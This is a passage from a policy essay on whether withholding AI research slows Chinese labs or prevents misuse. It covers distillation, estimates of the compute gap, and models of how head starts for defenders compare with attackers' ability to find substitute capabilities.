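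Events in 2026 give the first two steps some support. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training Mythos in January, delayed its release because of what it could do in a cyberattack, and released a preview in April. About four months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, and that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. Nobody had independently verified these results. If they are right, attackers could within months download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so Anthropic's caution had not been pointless.

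Chinese labs also release models often. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV. But a company can launch a model without revealing its method or weights, as Alibaba has done with its closed models, and Beijing's proposed export licences might further limit the release of weights. The second step is therefore a prediction about company strategy and government policy, both of which can change.

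The third step leaves out time, since even a short delay prevents some damage. A more careful version of the argument is that the delay will be too short to justify the cost of withholding. If the damage is $10 million a month, as in the earlier example, and withholding the research costs $50 million in lost benefits, then a six-month delay would be worth it but a three-month delay would not.

### What people said about slowing down in 2026

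The best-known statements about China and restraint in 2026 concerned the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree to limit how fast they improve their models, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, opens an essay for ChinaTalk with the quoted passage.

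Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first, but he still wanted companies to slow down.

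President Trump answered the first essay a day after it appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also wanted "some guardrails" as long as the country did not lose its edge over China (Republic World, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*).

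David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accepted that the two leading companies might slow down voluntarily, but he objected to a general halt and to new rules. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were dangerous enough, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, but he opposed their asking for regulation in return. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. A day later he told CBS News, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports.

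Chinese analysts saw the call to slow down as an attempt to lock in an American lead. The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, interviewed several of them:

- Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers".
- Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could absorb the cost of safety tests and audits while later entrants would struggle, so the rules would mainly slow the leaders' competitors.
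- Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics said that the demands were framed as safety but showed a desire to preserve American dominance.
- Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences praised Chinese open-weight models for challenging a few American firms' monopoly on technology and prices.

A party newspaper's choice of analysts is weak evidence of what Chinese labs will do. But the suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had asked for a slowdown and tighter controls on China in the same essay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leading state may pause while the trailing one races to catch up. On its reading, the trailing state stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, and taking away its chips does not have that effect. Similarly, a Chinese lab would have a reason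 to withhold a method if it shared American fears about it, but not if it saw those fears as a pretext.

### Why withholding a paper is different

Amodei, Trump and Sacks all worry that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed AI development too much. That would make restraint harmful rather than futile. When a lab is deciding whether to publish a paper, the same worry is mostly a reason to withhold it, because the lab can still use a method it keeps secret.

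Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead of a Chinese one. If it stops work for three months, its lead falls to four months. If it keeps working but publishes a method that saves the Chinese lab two months, its lead falls to five. If it keeps working and withholds the method, it stays seven months ahead. Someone who wants above all to keep the lead would therefore withhold the method, unless publishing it sped up American labs by at least as much as the Chinese one.

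Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that the main task for democracies was to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Publishing a useful method that Chinese labs lacked would help it do so. Safety research is a partial exception. Amodei wants other companies to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and a technique that made Chinese models less likely to escape control would protect Americans too.

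Holding back finished models is closer to withholding a paper than to slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) considers what would happen if American labs kept new models from the public for an extra six months. If following American labs saves Chinese ones about six months of work, the Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change, or might even widen. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

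The futility argument is stronger when the aim of withholding research is to prevent misuse, but only if Chinese labs publish the method. If they use it without publishing it, criminals still don't have it.

If the aim of withholding a method is to keep China behind, success depends much more on how long a Chinese lab takes to find the method than on whether the lab then publishes it. The argument that restraint is futile because Chinese labs publish everything is therefore a reason against withholding to prevent misuse, but hardly a reason against withholding to keep China behind.

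### Whether China can depend on American research and not need it

Some people in the American debate say that Chinese labs depend on American research, which is hard to reconcile with others' claim that withholding it would change nothing. ChinaTalk estimates that without American advances to follow, Chinese labs would be roughly twice as far behind as they are. If much of that difference comes from published research, the futility argument is wrong in its first step, that Chinese labs would soon reach the same results whatever American labs did. Withholding research would then slow them down and delay their own publication of the results.

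If Chinese labs depend little on American papers, the argument's first step holds, but publishing would not help those labs much either. An opponent of withholding then has to show that it would substantially slow American research or weaken American defences, or that a Chinese lab will soon publish the same thing. Those may be good reasons, but they need evidence about the effects of withholding on the United States and about Chinese publishing, not just the claim that China is a formidable competitor.

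One reply is that Chinese labs can depend heavily on American AI without depending on papers. ChinaTalk lists several other ways for them to benefit:

- They can distil an American model.
- They can wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data more cheaply.
- Spies can steal secrets or weights.
- Researchers can pick up ideas from blog posts or at parties in San Francisco.

If most of the help comes through these channels, Chinese labs may depend heavily on American research and still lose little when a paper isn't published.

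The substitution rates used earlier show how much this matters. Suppose a Chinese lab would discover a withheld method independently at a rate of 0.5 a year, learn it through theft or talk at a rate of 0.5, and get the same capability by distillation at a rate of 1. The rates add up to 2 a year, so withholding the paper delays the lab by six months on average. If the American lab prevented distillation, the average delay would be a year. If it also prevented theft and talk, the average delay would be two years. These rates are invented, but at any rates, withholding a paper delays a rival longer when the other channels are closed.

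Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil models, steal weights or copy secrets, and writes that leading labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. Distillation requires access to a model that has the capability, so a lab that withheld a paper but sold access to the model might still give the capability away. Keeping the model private as well would prevent distillation.

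This reply weakens the case for withholding papers from China, especially when a lab's security is poor. It weakens the case for withholding them to prevent misuse less. Most criminals cannot break into a leading lab or hire its researchers, so they may have to wait until somebody publishes the method or releases a model with the capability. That wait would end if a Chinese lab copied the capability and released the weights.

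### Whether any lead would be enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. Nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Judging by American policy, Qian writes, the implicit answer seems to be "the larger, the better". In a clip that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that China was trailing "substantially" and that the United States had to keep its lead.

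Qian's explanation is that Americans judge the gap by a loose collection of fears. Measures of general ability keep showing Chinese models months behind, but people point to something else that might let China catch up, such as talent, electricity or data. Qian thinks that none of these matters much over the period of a slowdown:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers returning from America | Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
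| About twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China is short of the advanced chips needed to turn power into AI |
| More data | Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other |

Other people worry that China is better at selling AI, spreading it through the economy or getting foreigners to use its open models. Because someone can always name another Chinese strength, Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the related problem of which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long.

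The best answer to Qian is that it is reasonable to want a margin of safety, but the margin can be finite. Estimates of the gap may be wrong, theft could close it suddenly, and falling behind could be hard to reverse. Noahpinion points out that AI hacking has no equivalent of mutually assured nuclear destruction, because a country with much better AI could both attack and defend. It also argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. But if the best estimate of the lead is seven months, the estimate could be wrong by three, and the government wants two more in reserve, the United States could still slow down by two months and keep that margin.

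Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so the American lab might work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could use twice as much computing power for research as China, still extend its lead, and use the rest for safety, security and running AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power.

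These calculations show that a sufficient lead could exist, but not that politicians would recognise it. Parrack's calculation also depends on export controls continuing to work. Amodei's willingness to slow down now is some evidence against Qian's prediction, since he evidently thinks the current lead allows it. But he also wants the largest possible lead, a goal that doesn't specify when a lead is large enough. Trump had the same evidence of an American lead and drew the opposite conclusion.

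If Qian is right, people who overestimate Chinese progress will also overestimate how soon a Chinese lab will publish a dangerous method, and may give up on preventing misuse too early. The same fears could lead a lab that wants to keep China behind to withhold its papers indefinitely while it waits for a lead that feels safe. A fixed embargo, like the six months Google puts on papers it considers strategic, avoids this if the lab keeps to the date.

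## How far Chinese AI progress depends on published US research

The futility argument starts from the claim that Chinese labs would soon reach any result an American lab withheld. How soon depends partly on whether they learn from American publications or in other ways. Withholding research blocks some of the channels and leaves the rest open:

| Channel | What a Chinese lab gets from it | Blocked by withholding research? |
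|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Ideas, and evidence that they work | Yes |
| Code | A working version of a method | Yes |
| Open weights | A trained model to study or build on | Yes |
| Distillation | Outputs of an American model to train on | No |
| Datasets and training environments for sale | Material that American labs bought earlier | No |
| People who move or talk | Know-how that nobody has written down | No |
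| Theft | Secrets or weights | No |

A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a faulty program, on which a model practises by trial and error. In an example from ChinaTalk, a lab that waits a few months to buy environments pays a tenth of what an identical rival pays for the same ones.

Chinese labs also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. These chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They make it easier for the labs to use research findings, though the chips themselves don't contain any.

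A product launch can show rivals that an approach works, even if the research behind it stays secret. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes someone familiar with DeepSeek as saying the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. The launch convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

### What Chinese labs gain from distillation

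Distillation has received the most attention of these channels. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million interactions with its models as attempted distillation by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

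Distillation helps because American labs now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A Chinese lab that trains on the finished American model's answers can skip much of this experimenting. When DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples from its strongest, for example, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

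That was a single test. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", with massive gains for some capabilities, particularly where a lab has no full training process of its own. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, found patchy evidence across many kinds of test. This evidence weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs several-fold. Epoch AI adds that distillation probably can't replace reinforcement learning altogether, so a lab that distils still needs its own training environments.

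Chinese labs also differ in how much they distil. The blogger behind Interconnected, who visited most of the leading ones, objects to claims that the whole country distils, since the accusations at the time concerned three labs out of many. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique", which is true of developers who distil their own models. The American companies object to customers using it to train competing models, which they say their terms of service forbid. That dispute does not affect how much the technique helps.

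### The estimate of thirteen to fourteen months

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American ones. The difference of about seven months covers every way of following, from distillation to theft. To reach it, ChinaTalk combined a measurement by Epoch AI with a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

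The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A seven-month gap means that the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did seven months earlier.

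Other measures make the gap look smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart in March 2026, with scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. That percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and it can't be converted into months.

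Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Its figure of six to seven months doesn't include this correction.

The Institute for Progress starts from computing power. As ChinaTalk describes it, the calculation has three steps:

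1. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, a ratio of 16 should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese labs. The Institute bases this on the scarce evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

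Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the gap Epoch measured. This match is some evidence for the Institute's distillation figure if the Institute derived that figure without using the measured gap.

80,000 Hours reports the same estimate differently, saying that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. The two versions agree if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Having four times as many chips is two doublings, which are worth 6.5 months.

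The result depends heavily on the ratio. Parrack, whose estimates came up earlier, thinks that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as a leading Chinese one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. Epoch AI works with a ratio of about ten between labs at the frontier and those with less computing power, including the Chinese ones. At 3.25 months per doubling, these ratios give:

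| Ratio of computing power | Predicted American lead | Left to explain if the real gap is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (Institute for Progress) | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 5.3 (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 3.5 (Parrack) | 5.9 months | nothing |

The last column is the time that Chinese labs have to make up by following American labs or through their own inventions. It is about half a year with the Institute's ratio and nothing with Parrack's. If the true gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk's correction implies, even the Institute's ratio leaves only four months. The ratios compare different things, and the Federal Reserve's national shares are probably the least suitable for comparing labs. But Parrack also compared leading labs, so the disagreement isn't only about definitions.

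Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute's view that distillation halves it. Researchers at the Centre put the gap at three to six months.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of papers. The Institute compares labs by computing power and credits part of the difference to distillation. American and Chinese labs have been reading the same papers all along, so the relationship between computing power and capability already includes the benefit of reading them, and neither the 13 months nor the 6.5 reflects it. Chinese labs that had never seen an American paper might be much more than 13 months behind.

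### What Chinese labs take from American papers

Chinese labs depend on past American research. They build on modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and scaling laws (which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data). Epoch AI credits all three to OpenAI and Google.

Some of the methods Chinese labs have published build on US research. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a way of training a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. It simplifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a modified version of Muon, an optimizer that the US-based researcher Keller Jordan described in a 2024 blog post, which a rule covering only formal papers would not have restricted.

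An American lab can withhold only results it hasn't yet published. Chinese labs needed the Transformer, but that doesn't show how much withholding one more paper would slow them down.

Counting papers doesn't reveal much about this dependence either. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports Stanford's finding that China leads the world in AI publications and patents. This shows that China does a great deal of research, but not whose ideas it uses. Citations are better evidence, since they record which earlier papers researchers acknowledge. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, and a lab may cite a method it would have found itself a month later. Researchers may also fail to cite a paper that gave them an idea.

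Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but withheld the full method until well after the announcement. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics who knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training procedure built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

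After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, including DeepSeek with R1. Some used several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into doing it themselves.

These cases suggest that a capable team often needs only the news that a method works and a rough idea of how. But they are also the cases people remember. If a lab kept a method's existence secret, there would be no replication to write about. The study of ICLR papers found that simultaneous discoveries on the same topic seem to be rare in AI, so some results might stay secret for a long time if their discoverers announced nothing.

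Like the replications, the longer record suggests that Chinese labs did not depend mainly on the newest papers from OpenAI and Google. Both companies became much more secretive in 2023, yet the average gap since then has been only seven months. If Chinese labs had depended mainly on those papers, the gap should have widened as the companies published less, unless something else compensated. Distillation may well have compensated, since it grew over the same period, and academics and, to some extent, Google kept publishing.

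In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. ByteDance's researchers can read the same American papers as their competitors, so the papers evidently did not make up for the lack of distillation. This is only one company, and the account comes from a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of Zhang's remarks.

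Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, for several reasons:

- A lab that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leaders moved on.
- MiniMax and Z.ai, which was formerly called Zhipu, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to if they could copy everything.
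- Larger labs can copy smaller ones too, especially when the smaller ones publish.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "algorithmic secrets are leaky" and that neither country can therefore easily get far ahead of the other in methods. If that is right, the United States would gain little by withholding a paper from China, because the method would reach China through people or theft.

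In its 2026 policy paper, Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the United States in AI mainly to distillation and loopholes in export controls. It argues that stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese labs distil, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But it also wants to keep China behind, so it would have had reason to mention published research if it thought that was a large part of the problem.

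### What American labs take from China

Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese labs' progress. He said the labs had little computing power and had to find ways to use less. DeepSeek developed a version of the Transformer's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words in a text to each other, that needs less computation. Moonshot developed a different design that handles texts of up to a million tokens, or word fragments, with much less memory.

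Both companies published their work. Z.ai has since adopted DeepSeek's attention mechanism, so Chinese labs learn from each other's papers as well as from American ones. If an American lab withheld a method for making models cheaper to run, a Chinese lab might find a comparable one, and its Chinese competitors would soon use it.

American researchers read Chinese papers too. Ai2 has used DeepSeek's GRPO to train its OLMo models. In The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, two Stanford students wrote that a prominent researcher at a leading AI lab had told them many of the exciting new papers on training models with human feedback came from China. They said friends at Stanford agreed. These are anecdotes, but they describe a flow of ideas that counts of papers and patents leave out.

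Chan also notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at the leading AI conference NeurIPS in 2022. Many of them work in America. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. American labs therefore depend on China to educate a large part of their staff, while Chinese labs get few researchers back. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

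Pay is one reason for this. Qian estimates that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference for junior staff, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. But Rogelberg reports that far fewer AI experts are moving to the United States than before. If more stay in China, American labs will lose some of the know-how they now get by hiring, and will have to learn more from Chinese papers.

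All this makes it hard to say which papers are American. ResNet, an image-recognition design that the Stanford students describe as powering Tesla's driver-assistance software, came from Chinese researchers at the Beijing laboratory of Microsoft, an American company. Anyone measuring how much China depends on US research would have to assign that paper to one country.

### China as a fast follower

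The essayist Gwern Branwen is among those who see China's AI industry as a fast follower, which lets others find out what works and then copies it quickly and cheaply. The Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison implies that Chinese labs would slow down if US labs did.

AI Under Heaven finds the pattern in the timing of releases, with Chinese equivalents appearing roughly four to six months after each new kind of model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It credits the Chinese labs with original research and describes them as world leaders in making models more efficient, but it argues that even this research mostly serves to build imitations of American products. Liang said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Zhang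 had a similar worry when he ruled out distillation at ByteDance. According to the paraphrase, he thought it would let the company keep catching up but make it hard to get ahead.

Chan's evidence of original methods shows that Chinese labs can do more than copy, but not that they can set the direction of the field. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026, some observers took it as a sign that Chinese companies were no longer simply copying, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But one leaderboard is a narrow test, and no Chinese model had taken the lead on Epoch's broader index.

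A more serious objection is that Chinese labs could follow now and still lead later. Epoch AI notes that a lab which has caught up by copying needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead. The water-skier comparison leaves this out, because a skier can't move without the boat, whereas Chinese labs have their own researchers and some of their own chips. If American labs withheld their work, Chinese labs would have more reason to develop both. The Hindustan Times suggests that the United States might regret cutting them off, since distillation may keep China in second place.

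The effect of withholding papers depends on how Chinese labs follow American ones. If they do so mainly by watching American products and training on their outputs, they will keep following unless American labs also restrict access to their models.

### Why there is no figure for papers

ChinaTalk's numbers suggest that following American labs is worth about seven months to Chinese labs, and that distillation accounts for 6.5 of them. That leaves about half a month for all other channels combined, including papers. But that half month comes from subtracting one rough estimate from another, so a small error in either could double it or wipe it out. It also leaves out everything that both countries' labs have learned from the same papers.

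The upper end is also unclear. If distillation were worth only two months, the other channels and Chinese labs' own inventions would have to account for five months, and papers might contribute most of that or hardly any. If Parrack's ratio of computing power is right, there may be nothing left to explain. The evidence doesn't support any particular range for how many months Chinese labs gain from new American papers, but it suggests they currently gain more from American models than from new papers by the leading American labs, which publish little of their best work.

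Events in late 2026 may help narrow this down. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts the improvement will last. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. If distillation almost stopped and the gap stayed well below 13 months, Chinese labs would have to be getting more from other channels, or from their own research, than the Institute's estimate allows. But the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

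The Institute's scale can at least give a rough value for a single paper. If halving the computing power a lab needs is worth 3.25 months, a method that cuts that computing power by a fifth is worth about one month to a Chinese lab that doesn't yet have the method. The benefit lasts only until the lab would have found the method, or something as good, another way. If American labs don't know the method either, publishing it helps them too, and the gap may not change.

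## How much time withholding buys

Withholding a result can be worthwhile even if it only delays publication, but someone has to use the delay. In the earlier example, attackers with the method do $10 million of damage a month, so withholding it for six months prevents $60 million. This assumes the attacks end on the same date either way. Suppose instead that they end when software companies finish repairing their programs, which takes a year. If the companies start only when the method becomes public, the attacks last a year whether or not the lab withholds it. The delay then postpones $120 million of damage without preventing any. If the lab warns the companies when the delay begins, they finish six months after publication, and the damage is $60 million.

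Lead time is the time between when a lab could have published a result and when others have it anyway. A lab that wants to keep a rival behind can use this time itself, by building on the result. Preventing misuse depends on what other people do in that time, such as programmers who write patches, customers who install them and governments that pass rules.

Computer security has a routine for this. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker and waits 90 days before publishing it, with a possible extension of 30. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions for the routine to work:

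- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The maker can patch it before attackers discover it on their own.
- Working out an attack from the patch takes long enough for users to install the patch first.

They argue that AI is weakening all three. For example, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack, and now need only hours.

### A race between defenders and attackers

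Commey models a developer that gives selected defenders a model before releasing its weights to everyone. Attackers look for a substitute in the meantime and find one at a rate of λ a year. Defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate of μ a year, and the public release follows after τ years. The probability that a typical defender finishes before the attackers find a substitute and before the release is

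μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes first, given that at least one side finishes before the release. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before then.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Time until release | Defenders finish first | Attackers finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 6 months | 60% | 23% |
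| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 6 months | 43% | 51% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% | 88% |

In the remaining cases the release comes first. The last row might describe a remedy that requires a new law or new equipment. Waiting longer would hardly help in that case, because even without a release the defenders would finish first only one time in nine.

Speeding up the defenders improves their chance more than delaying the release does. In the first row, doubling the time until release raises their chance from 60 to 70 per cent, while doubling their speed raises it to 80. In the second row, doubling the time raises it from 43 to 45 per cent, while doubling their speed raises it to 61. Commey therefore recommends tying the release to milestones, such as tested patches, and not only to a date.

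The formula also works for a research paper if the lab can help defenders without publishing the method. A rival that might publish is then one more way for attackers to get the method. Suppose attackers would find it themselves at a rate of 0.95 a year, and a rival would publish it at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average. The combined rate is 2.95 a year, so a single rival moves the lab from the first row almost exactly to the second.

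Z.ai used a short delay of this kind in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With μ at 2.5, a defender would have about a 9 per cent chance of finishing in those two weeks.

All these rates are illustrative, including those from Commey. Real rates are unlikely to stay constant, and a single event, such as a leak, could help many attackers at once.

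### When withholding mainly delays defenders

Commey also compares how long each group has the capability over the long run, counting later years for less. If the developer restricts the model, a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ has the capability for

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

discounted years, where ρ is the discount rate. With ρ at 0.35, sophisticated attackers at λ = 0.95 have it for 2.09 discounted years and defenders at λ = 0.70 for 1.90. An immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Restriction therefore costs the defenders more time than it costs the attackers. In general, it gives attackers the advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

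This does not settle whether to release, because attackers may get more use than defenders out of the same time with the capability. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds more to their expected capability after a year (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

Attackers with little skill or money would probably find no substitute, so release gives them a capability that restriction would have denied them almost completely. The developer also cannot recall the weights if the harm turns out worse than expected.

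Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the range and in 32 per cent when he widened it. Release with safeguards also has no close equivalent for papers, because a paper can't include a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests.

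### How long a head start should last

In the game that Landolt and colleagues study, a lab decides how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, and can also work backwards from the patch once it ships.

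The chance of completing each step in a given week depends on the model. Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert. For a single flaw, the estimates for two of Anthropic's models imply these average times:

| Who has which model | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
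| Both have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get Mythos, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The defender ships first on average only when it alone has the better model. Denying Mythos to both sides leaves the attacker about a week and a half ahead, which is why Landolt and colleagues find that a head start for the defender also beats a complete embargo.

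The best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate release would. The researchers varied the estimates at random for four pairs of successive models, and a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. The best length depends on how much each week of delay costs the lab, which the researchers had to assume.

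In the game, the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole head start, and no other lab can release a comparable model. With substitution rates like those used above, the chance that attackers still lack a substitute after 24 weeks is 65 per cent at λ = 0.95 and only 25 per cent at λ = 3. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, so their 24 weeks is not a prediction of how long a lab could preserve the head start if rivals publish.

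Some evidence suggests that defenders can use a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. A lab with a new method could similarly give defenders access to a model built with it without publishing the paper.

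### GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper that described the model's design and how the company collected its training text. It released a small version immediately and larger ones over the following months. The full version came out in November, 264 days after the announcement.

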